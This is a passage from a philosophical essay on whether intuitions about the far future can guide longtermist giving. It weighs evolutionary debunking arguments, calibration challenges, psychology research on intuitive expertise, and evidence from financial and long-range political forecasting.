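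This answer weakens his case. None of our ancestors survived by forecasting presidential elections, so if evolution explains why some people forecast them well, it does so through abilities that developed for other purposes. If he accepts such by-products for elections, he cannot dismiss them for the far future just by calling them lucky. The two cases differ because forecasters have a track record on elections and nobody has one on the far future. That record would be good evidence of their skill even if no one could say how the skill evolved.

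The author also says that, without a good objection to his premise about evolution, he has no more reason to trust anyone's best guess than a dart-throwing chimp's. That would mean a reliability of exactly 0.5, but elsewhere in the post he says the right expectation is indeterminate. A lack of evolutionary pressure could support 0.5 if nothing else had shaped people's intuitions. Indeterminacy would need reasons on both sides, and the optimism he mentions is at most a reason on one side.

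### Street's dilemma and the reach of reasoning

The post adapts a well-known argument about morality. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street starts from the claim that evolution has had an enormous influence on what people value. She then challenges realists, who hold that truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, to explain how those truths relate to this influence.

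If evolution's influence on people's values has no relation to the truth about value, then those values could match the truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, realists have to say that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised truths about value. Street finds this scientifically implausible, because it is simpler to suppose that caring for one's children, for example, led to more surviving descendants whether or not it was objectively good. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, disputes this and claims that the main objections to such a tracking relation all fail.

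Street thinks that evolution shaped our values strongly and in the wrong way, whereas the forum post is mainly about a lack of influence, so the two arguments are open to different replies. Clarke-Doane notes that if evolution would have led people to the same basic moral beliefs in any case, they could not easily have believed otherwise. Those beliefs are then safe, provided they are true and the basic moral truths could not easily have differed. Longtermists cannot say this about their judgement calls, because these differ between people with the same evidence.

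Street's own solution is also of limited use to them. She rejects realism and takes truths about value to depend on people's attitudes, which explains how the two could match. A donor could accept this for the moral part of her judgement, such as whether a larger population is good, but not for the mechanisms, because nobody's attitudes determine whether bed nets will make the population larger or smaller.

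The most common reply to arguments of this kind is that general reasoning abilities also work on problems far removed from those for which evolution favoured them. Our ancestors gained nothing from understanding quantum mechanics or the age of the universe, yet people worked out both. If a lack of evolutionary pressure were enough to undermine a belief, we would have to reject most of modern science. Clarke-Doane gives a similar reply for mathematics. Evolution may have given people only simple beliefs about quantities and shapes, but they can reach advanced mathematics by looking for the theory that best systematises those beliefs, a method they already trust in science.

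This reply answers the premise about evolution by showing that people can acquire abilities that evolution never selected for. Good judgement about the far future could be one of them, but the reply does not show that people have it. Physicists reached quantum mechanics by making predictions, comparing them with experiments and abandoning theories that failed, rather than by following their intuitions, many of which the theory contradicts. Reasoning extended their knowledge because experiments could correct it. Intuitions about the far future have had no such correction, so the success of science does little to support them.

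Such reasoning seems to stop short of settling the Continuum Hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Realists about mathematics usually suspend judgement on it rather than choose whichever answer feels slightly more plausible. Clarke-Doane thinks this is because neither answer seems to belong to the uniquely best way of systematising what people already believe. The donor may be in the same situation if what she knows about population fits equally well with theories on which bed nets improve the far future and theories on which they make it worse.

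### Checking an intuition against something else

Calibrating an instrument means checking its readings against known values, which is different from a forecaster's calibration. Experiments provide a similar check on a theory. The philosopher Robert Cummins thinks that intuition fails because nobody can check it in this way. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (1998), he describes prediction as projecting a known pattern onto what is not yet known. How convincing the projection is depends on how sure people are of their observations and of the theory meant to capture the pattern.

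Cummins's example is Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The right response was to point it at objects of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out what Cummins would require of a similar test for intuition. The answers used to check it could not come from intuition, from any other source that needs checking, or from cases on which everyone already agrees. Only a well-developed theory of the subject would do, but a person who had one could use it to answer her questions, so Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

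This seems to describe the donor's problem exactly. If she had a theory that correctly predicted the long-run effects of bed nets, she could check her intuition against it, but she would no longer need the intuition.

The standard reply is that perception fails the same test. Irikefe gives the example of an eye examination, in which an ophthalmologist judges how well a patient reads letters from a chart. The result depends on the ophthalmologist's own eyesight. Someone may have tested that too, but the chain eventually reaches eyes that nobody has tested. Brian Weatherson thinks perception is still different because people can check one sense against another. Irikefe answers that touch and hearing need checking as much as sight does, so Cummins's rules would exclude them as well. Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, also doubts that scepticism about intuition is more reasonable than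 scepticism about our other faculties.

Cummins's rules are therefore too strict, since hardly anyone wants to stop trusting their eyes. But this reply doesn't make intuitions about the far future as trustworthy as sight. A person reaching for a cup she sees would often miss if her eyes were wrong, so each reach tests her sight, and she has done this thousands of times. These checks aren't beyond doubt, but they could have disagreed with her eyes and almost always agreed. The donor has no comparable series of checks. Whether her doubts about the far future would spread to all her other judgements is a separate question.

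Contact is not always enough for accurate judgement either. Irikefe describes a survey by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, who showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Donald Trump and Barack Obama and asked which crowd was larger. The Trump photograph was clearly half empty, but 15% of Trump voters chose it, compared with 3% of people who had not voted. Some of those Trump voters may have misjudged the photographs and others may have given the answer that suited their side, but in either case loyalty seems to have affected their answers, even with the evidence in front of them.

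Irikefe discusses a more moderate standard from Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, which they call extrapolative calibration. A person tests an instrument on the part of a subject where she knows the answers, then combines the results with an account of how the instrument works to justify trusting it on the rest. Galileo had to do something like this with the telescope. Irikefe reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that people tested it on towers and other objects on Earth but could not test it on the Moon's mountains and craters. Opponents such as Martin Horky argued that it might behave differently when pointed at the sky.

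Intuitions about the far future would have to be tested on forecasts whose outcomes people have already seen. A longtermist would also need to explain why skill at those forecasts should carry over to judging total consequences over thousands of years. Galileo could defend his telescope by saying that light passes through lenses in the same way whether it comes from a tower or from the Moon. It is much harder to say what stays the same between judging next year's election and judging a policy's effects on civilisations that do not yet exist.

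Irikefe defends extrapolation for only some philosophical intuitions. He thinks everyday judgement is likely to remain reliable in unusual cases that could easily happen in the world as it is, though he leaves it to experiments to settle whether it does. He compares this to how ordinary chess players can understand positions they have never seen because the board and the pieces are the same. He does not extend his defence to cases that would require different biological or physical processes. Far-future events need not break any laws of nature, but some that matter most to longtermists, such as the spread of digital minds, would change much of what people take for granted in everyday judgement. His defence therefore gives more support to the donor's intuitions about the effects of bed nets over the next few decades than to those about their effects over the next ten thousand years.

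### How much indirect access there is

Astronomers know some things about the far future without having any contact with it, so lack of contact does not rule out knowledge. Their example leaves open a weaker objection, that for most of the questions that matter to longtermists, people have too little indirect access to the far future to justify relying on their intuitions. This is a claim about degree, and philosophical argument alone cannot settle it.

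Longtermists have suggested ways to get by with very little access. One is to reduce the risk of extinction and leave the hard questions to later generations, who will know more. The forum post argues that this assumes that later generations will be more confident than we are about whether reducing the risk is good, that they will be right, and that the benefit if it turns out to be good is greater than the harm if it turns out to be bad. These are all claims about the far future. They may be easier to judge than the far future's total value, but judging them still requires some access.

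Another suggestion is to treat the considerations people have found as a sample of those they have not. The author quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik, who takes the example of starting fights with strangers. Nearly every consideration anyone can think of counts against it, so Tomasik expects most of the undiscovered ones to do so as well. The author objects, much as DiGiovanni does, that the sample is biased in an unknown direction. For example, someone who already thinks fighting is wrong may find it easier to think of its bad effects. Tomasik's method would provide some indirect access only if people knew roughly what the bias was.

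A simple model shows why the amount of access matters and why asking how distant an outcome is may not be enough. Suppose a donor correctly judges that the first effect of an action is good, and that effect influences the far future through a series of stages. At each stage, the effect has a 90% chance of staying good or bad, as it was, and a 10% chance of switching. If the stages are independent, the chance that the effect is still good after *n* stages is ½ + ½(0.8)ⁿ.

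| Number of stages | Chance that the final effect is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 51% |

In this model, the donor's judgement weakens at every stage but always remains slightly better than chance. This is what DiGiovanni's opponents mean when they say an intuition must be worth at least something.

The result depends on her knowing that every stage is more likely than not to preserve the sign. Suppose nine of the ten stages are as before, but for the other she can only justify a probability between 40% and 90%. It might be the stage at which a larger population makes the future better or worse. The chance that the final effect is good then lies between about 49% and 55%, so she can no longer say that her judgement is better than a coin toss. Learning more about the other nine stages would not solve the problem, because even if she were certain that all nine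 preserved the sign, the range would be 40% to 90%, which still includes values on both sides of one half.

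## Experiments on when intuitive judgement is accurate

People often have good intuitions that they cannot explain, so a donor might hope that her intuitions about the far future are good too. Psychologists have studied for decades when such intuitions can be trusted. Gary Klein studied professionals who make good decisions quickly, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuition went wrong. They spent several years looking for where they disagreed, and report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they found few disagreements.

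### How intuition becomes a skill

Klein and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews, expecting to find that they chose between two plans. The commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, and if it seemed likely to work, they went ahead. They could do this because they had learned what to look for over more than ten years of fighting fires. Kahneman and Klein both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's explanation that intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation reminds a person of what they learned from earlier ones.

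One study examined nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were responding to, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

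Chess gives a better idea of how much learning this takes. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly notice the most promising moves, which mediocre players often don't even consider. Later researchers estimated that a master recognises between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces and needs about 10,000 hours to learn them. Ratings based on wins and losses leave little doubt that the skill is real.

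Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning observable signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They cite a review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts.

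These requirements resemble DiGiovanni's conditions for trusting an intuition, and neither set includes understanding the mechanism. The nurses could not have explained why their signs predicted infection, but they were right to rely on them because they had seen, over many cases, which babies fell ill and which did not.

A donor has no such series for the far future. It is less clear whether the far future also lacks valid cues. Kahneman and Klein think some environments have almost none. Their example is how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Kahneman and Klein think that when people have had no chance to learn valid cues, their intuitions can be correct only by luck or magic. If nothing more can be said about the donor, her intuition is worthless, and its reliability is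 therefore determinate.

### Feedback that misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and "wicked" if its feedback teaches people the wrong lesson. Chess is kind because a bad move usually hurts the player within the same game.

Kahneman and Klein illustrate a wicked environment with an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them. Suppose he picked patients at random, and half of those he touched fell ill, compared with 5% of the others. He would have seen that the patients he suspected were ten times as likely to develop typhoid as the others, and this would have strengthened his belief in a skill he did not have.

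The donor gets some feedback of this kind. She can find out how many nets the malaria charity delivered and how many deaths they probably prevented, and other donors may praise her choice. All of this feedback could be accurate and still give her no information about the total effects over thousands of years. If she treats it as evidence about those effects, her confidence will grow whether the nets make the far future better or worse.

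Accurate feedback does not always correct people either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could foresee how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

People can also be skilled at one task and have no skill at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. Financial analysts may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. They get plenty of feedback on short-term questions, which makes them confident, while feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. Similarly, an expert in global health might be very good at predicting how many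 people will use a bed net, but this would not show that she can predict how the nets will affect later centuries.

### Why inconsistency only pulls judgement towards chance

Poor feedback could make intuition worthless or even worse than worthless. Much of the evidence on professional judgement concerns inconsistency, which can make intuition worthless but no worse than that.

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. The patients had been diagnosed independently. For each clinician, Goldberg built a statistical model that estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. He then compared the clinicians' accuracy with that of their models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate, although they were based entirely on the clinicians' own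 judgements. They did better because they applied the same weights every time, while the clinicians sometimes judged identical scores differently.

Suppose a clinician's method is right 60% of the time, but in 30% of cases tiredness or distraction makes her answer at random. She is right in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57% of cases. More distraction would bring her accuracy closer to 50%, but never below it.

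Kahneman and Klein also report a review by William Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 studies comparing clinical judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Most of the tasks were noisy or complex, and the rules often failed too, but they stayed above chance by applying weak cues consistently.

A fixed rule for adding up weak reasons needs a measurable outcome and many similar cases, from which someone can work out which cues matter and in which direction. Without these, a longtermist who wrote down her reasons and applied such a rule could make her judgements more consistent, but she would not know whether the rule was consistently right or wrong.

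### Errors that run in one direction

People do worse than chance only when they respond to something that tends to go with the wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but nearly everyone first thinks it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Kahneman and Klein report that about 50% of students at the most selective American universities get this wrong, and up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Students in the latter group would have done much better by tossing a coin to choose between 5 and 10 cents.

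People make similar mistakes about things they see every day. In experiments published in 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed university students drawings of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The ball travels in a straight line, because the wall of the tube no longer pushes it sideways. Many students drew a path that kept curving in the same direction as the tube. McCloskey thought they were relying on an intuitive theory in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. The experiments show that people can make systematic errors about motion even after a lifetime of seeing objects move. They don't show that intuitions about motion are generally worse than chance, since other students drew the correct path.

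Anchoring can distort an estimate by changing which examples come to mind. Suppose researchers ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, ask others whether it costs more or less than $30,000, and then ask both groups to estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect their estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens, so both groups estimate the average from a skewed sample of cars. They also confidently deny that the first question influenced them.

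DiGiovanni describes much the same process, in which people's habits and interests affect which considerations they come across. The car experiment supports him on two points, that the skew can go either way and that people cannot detect it by introspection. But a researcher who knows the anchor can predict which way the estimates will move, whereas nobody has a comparable account of everything that has shaped a donor's sense of the far future.

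Kahneman and Klein think that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so the donor's intuition may be wrong even if it is unusually strong. In their view, confidence depends largely on how well a person's information fits together, and flimsy information can fit together very well. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people can even be more confident when they are wrong. He gave people questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were. They tended to be more confident when they chose the more popular answer, so confident answers were more often correct on questions that most people got right, but more often wrong on questions that most people got wrong.

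Koriat's explanation is that people draw on largely the same considerations and feel sure when most of those that come to mind agree. For example, many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia because most of what they have heard about Australia involves Sydney. Longtermists who have read the same books may feel sure of the same conclusion for a similar reason. Their agreement and their confidence would then both come from what they had read, so neither would provide much independent support for the other.

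These experiments are all limited as evidence about intuition in general because researchers choose questions that people tend to get wrong, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Kahneman and Klein repeat the original claim of research on biases, that mental shortcuts are usually useful but sometimes cause severe and systematic errors, and they agree that most everyday intuitions are sound.

The reliability of intuition therefore depends on how common misleading problems are. Suppose a donor's intuition is right on 80% of ordinary problems and 20% of misleading ones. If a share *t* of the problems she faces are misleading, her reliability is 0.8(1 − *t*) + 0.2*t*, or 0.8 − 0.6*t*. In everyday life *t* is probably small, because people who keep making the same mistake tend to find out. For the far future, she may be able to justify only a range for *t*. If that range is 0.3 to 0.6, her reliability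 lies between 0.44 and 0.62, and she cannot say that her intuition is better than a coin toss unless she can show that *t* is below 0.5.

This supports the step in DiGiovanni's argument that most needs support, from lack of access to the mechanisms to systematic error. People sometimes err in a consistent direction without noticing, but we don't know how often they do so about the far future.

### The two stock-market studies

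DiGiovanni cites none of this work in his 2025 essay. For the claim that intuitions can point away from the truth, he cites two studies of stock-market predictions, which he describes as evidence that people can be systematically overconfident. But overconfident people can still be right more often than chance, so whether the studies support his claim depends on what each one measured.

In a study by Gustaf Törngren and Henry Montgomery (2004), people chose wrongly more often than they would have by chance. The study had two experiments, each with about 20 analysts, brokers and financial journalists and about 30 psychology students. Participants saw the past prices of well-known Swedish shares, two at a time, and picked the one that would do better over the next month. They also said how sure they were, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. Montgomery summarises the study in the last part of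 a Swedish magazine series that opens with Sjöberg (2013), *Psykologi ökar förståelsen för ekonomiskt beteende*.

| | Average confidence | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, first experiment | 63% | 40% |
| Professionals, second experiment | 67% | 40% |
| Students, first experiment | 58% | 50% |
| Students, second experiment | 59% | 52% |

The professionals did significantly worse than chance. They said they relied mainly on their knowledge of the companies, whereas the students said they guessed, followed their intuition or looked at the previous month's results. Montgomery suggests that the professionals' knowledge was useless for predicting prices, which already reflected it, but that they could use it to justify whatever they were inclined to believe. This would explain their confidence but not their 40% accuracy, because useless knowledge should have left them at 50%.

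The professionals may have been unlucky together. Professionals who read the same news tend to favour the same shares, so one unexpected event can make them all wrong at once. As an extreme case, suppose each experiment had ten pairs of shares and every professional made the same choices. The two experiments would contain only 20 independent predictions, of which 8 were correct. Someone tossing a coin would get 8 or fewer right about 25% of the time.

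Larger studies give little reason to expect such a poor result in general. Montgomery, in Sjöberg's series, also reports a later study of American analysts' price forecasts for 417 large companies. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.11. If both were normally distributed, an analyst with this correlation would pick the better of two shares about 53.5% of the time. The analysts did slightly better than chance on average, though worse in some months, but their forecasts were not significantly better than assuming that prices would stay the same.

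The other study that DiGiovanni cites shows only overconfidence. He cites the 2010 journal version of *The Dynamics of Overconfidence*, a 2005 discussion paper by Deaves, Lüders and Schröder. The study uses a monthly survey of about 350 people who work in German finance. They forecast the level of the DAX, the main German share index, six months ahead and gave a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing it.

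The six-month forecasts overlapped, so one surprise in the market could make several of them wrong. The researchers therefore converted the forecasts into one-month forecasts by assuming that each person expected steady growth. If the forecasters had been well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would have contained the true level. In the best months about 80% did, and in many months fewer than half did.

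These forecasters received regular, unambiguous feedback. They responded by widening their ranges after a miss and narrowing them after a success, but the ranges stayed much too narrow. More experienced forecasters did slightly worse, with about 1.2% fewer correct ranges for every three additional years of experience. They could have done better without foreseeing the market, by using the index's past movements to estimate how wide a 90% range should be.

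None of this shows that the forecasters picked the wrong direction. Suppose the index stands at 4,000 and someone predicts a rise to between 4,100 and 4,300. If it reaches 4,500, her range was too narrow, but she was right that it would rise. The survey also asked whether the market would rise or fall, but Deaves and colleagues left those answers out of their analysis. Their study therefore doesn't support the claim that intuitions point away from the truth.

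Other figures on financial forecasts can be misread in the same way. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which experts were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. That 23% should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options, because the economists in the survey divide their probabilities among several ranges for figures such as growth or inflation. A random choice among ten equally likely ranges would be right 10% of the time, so the experts may have known quite a lot and still been far too confident.

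Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* comes closer to showing error in a consistent direction. It reports that a research firm collected 6,584 predictions about American shares by well-known commentators and found that they were right 47% of the time on average. That is only slightly below 50%, and many of the commentators were predicting the same market in the same years. Financial forecasting therefore provides good evidence of overconfidence but only weak evidence that anyone's intuition is reliably worse than a coin toss.

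### What experiments cannot measure

Each of these studies compared a judgement with a known answer, such as a blood test, the path of a ball or the price of a share a month later. No experiment can do this for the far future. If a researcher asked people which of two policies would turn out better after ten thousand years in a simulated world, then ran the simulation to check, the result would measure how well people understand the simulation. To apply that result to the real future, the researcher would already have to know that the simulation captured the mechanisms that matter.

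Experiments can still test whether intuitions about the far future are consistent. Suppose a researcher shows a donor many pairs of actions, describes each pair in two equivalent ways, and finds that she reverses her choice in 40% of the pairs. Exactly one of her two answers is right in each of those pairs, so her reliability across them is 0.5. She could be right in all of the remaining 60% or in none of them, so her overall reliability is between 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

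A test like this could show that a donor's intuition is less reliable than she thinks, without anyone knowing how the far future turns out. But it could never show that her intuition is better than chance, because a donor who never reversed a choice could be anywhere from always wrong to always right.

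## Forecasting records and how far they carry over

We can check a hunch about next year's politics against the outcome, unlike an intuition about the far future. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis uses the record of political forecasting to answer Greaves and Mogensen. He argues that people do better than chance when they put exact numbers on political questions they barely understand, and that they judge the long-run effects of an action in much the same way, so their guesses about those effects should also be better than nothing.

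### Lewis's argument and his scores

Lewis's main example is a question that opened in December 2017 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It asked whether any EU member besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. He knew little about the politics of the other 27 countries, several of which had elections coming up. A day after the question opened, he put the chance at 10%, and no country scheduled a referendum. He points out that someone with a wide enough imprecise credence could not have said whether to accept an even bet against a referendum, although it was a good bet.

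Forecasters have less statistical guidance on other questions. Suppose they were asked in early 2019 whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff. They could look up how quickly staff left the Trump administration. But if the media then reported rumours that Mulvaney might lose his job, forecasters would have no rule for deciding whether to raise the chance of his leaving from 10% to 11% or to 67%.

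Lewis sees the same features in the choice between the malaria charity and Make-A-Wish. Both problems involve several chains of uncertain inference that affect each other, and people may have missed something in each that is more important than anything they have found. He accepts that the long-run question may be harder, but doesn't think it is a different kind of problem.

Forecasters also work quickly. A superforecaster, one of the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, told Lewis that a first forecast takes about an hour, too little time to study everything relevant. Philip Trammell has suggested that when people think about a hard choice, their guesses are at first no better than random, and that this period could last anywhere from thousandths of a second to thousands of years. Lewis takes the success of quick forecasts as a sign that the period tends to be short,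 even in cases of complex cluelessness.

Lewis reports an average Brier score of about 0.23 for his own forecasts and about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. On the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better and always saying "50%" scores 0.25, he would barely have beaten that strategy and the median forecaster would have done worse.

But Lewis uses Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. This is clear from his referendum forecast, which gave 10% to something that did not happen. That scores 0.1², or 0.01, on the shorter scale, but he reports 0.02. Always saying "50%" to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5 on the longer scale, so he and the median forecaster both did much better.

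Even so, it is easy to score better than someone who always says "50%" when most of the events don't happen. If only 10% of them happened, someone who knew only this could say "10%" every time and score 0.18, which is better than Lewis's 0.23. Lewis says he chose 10% for the referendum mostly because he had a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. The donor has no base rate for how often a fall in child mortality improves the far future. Lewis replies that forecasters need more than base rates, as with Mulvaney, but we can't tell from his scores how much of his success came from anything else.

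### Experts, chimps and simple rules

The best-known study of political forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), gives a better idea of how hard it is to beat a base rate. It reported specialists' forecasts of events one to five years ahead. Many people remember the result as the Long Now Foundation repeats it, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", meaning no better than random guessing.

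Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024) that the study never showed experts to be no better than the chimp. It did show that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields and rules that simply extrapolated base rates. Lewis adds that even untrained undergraduates do better than chance, citing work by Barbara Mellers and colleagues.

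Lewis is right that people beat random guessing, which is the comparison he needs. But the rules that Tetlock's experts struggled to outperform used only past frequencies, and a forecaster who does about as well as such a rule may know little beyond those frequencies. Knowing past frequencies does not help with kinds of events for which none have been recorded.

There is also evidence that exact numbers are worth giving. Lewis notes that rounding forecasts into a few broad bands makes them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. DiGiovanni accepts this for fairly familiar subjects. He says the evidence supports a few decimal places of precision, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's *War and Chance* (2021).

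Each extra digit improves a forecast only slightly. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "93%", rounding her answer to 90% worsens her expected Brier score by (0.93 − 0.90)², or 0.0009. Researchers need a great many forecasts to detect a difference that small. When they do detect one, it shows that the second digit carried information. That would be impossible if forecasters had no idea whether such events were nearer to 40% or 90% likely, so very wide credences on ordinary political questions discard information that people have.

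### Forecasts over decades

Almost all of these forecasts concern the next few years. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. The review found that past forecasters rarely said how confident they were, often had little incentive to be accurate, and usually left no simple rule to compare their results against.

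Many forecasters also wrote too vaguely for anyone to score them, but some were specific. The review, which Coefficient Giving now hosts, quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion.

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he asked 34 people about a similar list. The second group also forecast whether various borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score all the answers. They counted four people in the first group and eleven in the second as experts on nuclear proliferation, because those people had worked or published on it.

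The table shows the scores for nuclear proliferation on the scale from 0 to 1. The third column is the score of someone who knew in advance what share of the questions would turn out "yes" and gave that figure as the probability for every question. The last two columns are approximate because they come from the straight line that the researchers fitted to the scores.

| Years ahead | Questions that turned out "yes" | Always stating the true share | Experts | Other forecasters |
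|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 4 of 42 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 5 of 42 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Errors grew with time, but so did the number of countries that had changed, which made the questions harder. Relative to someone who knew the true share of countries that had changed, the forecasters did better at 10 and 25 years than at five. They spent only about a minute on each country. When experts put a chance above 50%, they were right 51 times out of 66, compared with 46 out of 83 for other forecasters.

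Border changes were harder to foresee. Errors grew by about 0.005 a year instead of 0.002. People who had published on secession and border disputes did no better than the other forecasters, although both groups did slightly better than they would have by using the true share as their forecast.

For both subjects, the number of years ahead and the forecaster's expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation must have come from other factors, such as which country the question was about. This fits DiGiovanni's view that distance in time is not what makes the future hard to judge. It also supports Lewis, because it means long horizons do not automatically make forecasts worthless.

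Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about their results. They had few forecasters, and they chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes to give the forecasters a fair chance. They describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. If errors about borders kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 0.25, the score for always saying "50%", after about 44 years. The errors may not grow linearly, but a longtermist can learn little about the next thousand years from 25 years of data.

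Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew. A steady risk of 10% every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years, but most people who put the five-year risk at 10% or more gave 25-year estimates lower than this calculation implies, though the researchers note that the risk might not have been steady. The same habit would matter much more over very long periods, since a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years.

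The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the proliferation experts put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25 years, while the other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have averaged 0.85, a worse score than the others' 0.73.

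The experts' lead on this question therefore depended on whether a single event occurred. Longtermists care most about events of this kind, and a record that includes none of them is weak evidence of who judges them well. The experts' better scores are also of almost no use for predicting the next century, because the experts put the risk over 100 years at 40% and the others put it at 42%.

Forecasts of new technology tend to be less accurate the further ahead they look. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes an assessment by Fye and colleagues (2013), who counted a forecast as successful if the technology arrived within 30% of the predicted time. For example, a forecast made in 2000 about 2020 succeeded if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. About 38% or 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those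 for 11 years or more.

This drop is striking because longer forecasts had wider windows in which to be correct. But a success rate of 14% may still be better than chance, since a random guess could name almost any year. The success rate also doesn't distinguish between a technology that arrived late and one that never arrived. A donor who funded research because she thought a technology would be useful might do well even if it came ten years later than she expected.

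### Forecasting what an action changes

Most of these forecasts address a different question from the donor's. A funding proposal on the website Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, separates state forecasts, about what the world will be like, from impact forecasts, about the difference an action will make. The population estimate from 1980 was a state forecast, so its author could succeed by following a strong trend, without knowing how any one policy would affect the number of births.

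The donor needs an impact forecast. In a later report to Manifund, the researcher behind the proposal noted that almost all earlier research had studied state forecasts. Impact forecasts are harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Randomised trials address this problem by comparing people who received a programme with similar people who did not.

In the closest test of the donor's task, *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis asked 863 academic experts to forecast the results of seven large experiments. The experiments tested programmes such as psychotherapy and soft-skills training, and measured outcomes such as employment and vaccination. Given two policies and an outcome, 65% of individual experts picked the policy that worked better.

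That is well above chance, and the experts had no formula for the answer. They were also judging what each policy would cause, so Lewis's argument does not depend only on state forecasts. But the experiments measured one outcome at a time, such as how many people got vaccinated. Nobody asked the experts whether the more effective policy would make the world better once all its consequences had occurred.

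*Forecasting Social Science* covers a larger set of impact forecasts, with 53,298 predictions about 100 research projects between 2020 and 2024. For the 66 projects that had results, forecasters on average expected larger effects than the researchers found. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, and experts in the relevant field did no better than non-experts.

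A donor who systematically overestimates programmes can still choose the better of two. If she doubles every effect, a programme that saves ten lives will still look better to her than one that saves five. But overestimation can mislead her when she compares a programme with doing nothing, because she may think a useless or slightly harmful programme is worth having. Judging whether an action improves the far future at all also means comparing it with doing nothing.

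Few studies test forecasts of an action's effects over many years. In one experiment, 511 experienced forecasters, academics and lay people made 25,980 forecasts about seven randomised trials that had each followed participants for at least five years. Forecasters and academics did better than lay people, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Details about the programme or the place where it ran did not noticeably improve their forecasts.

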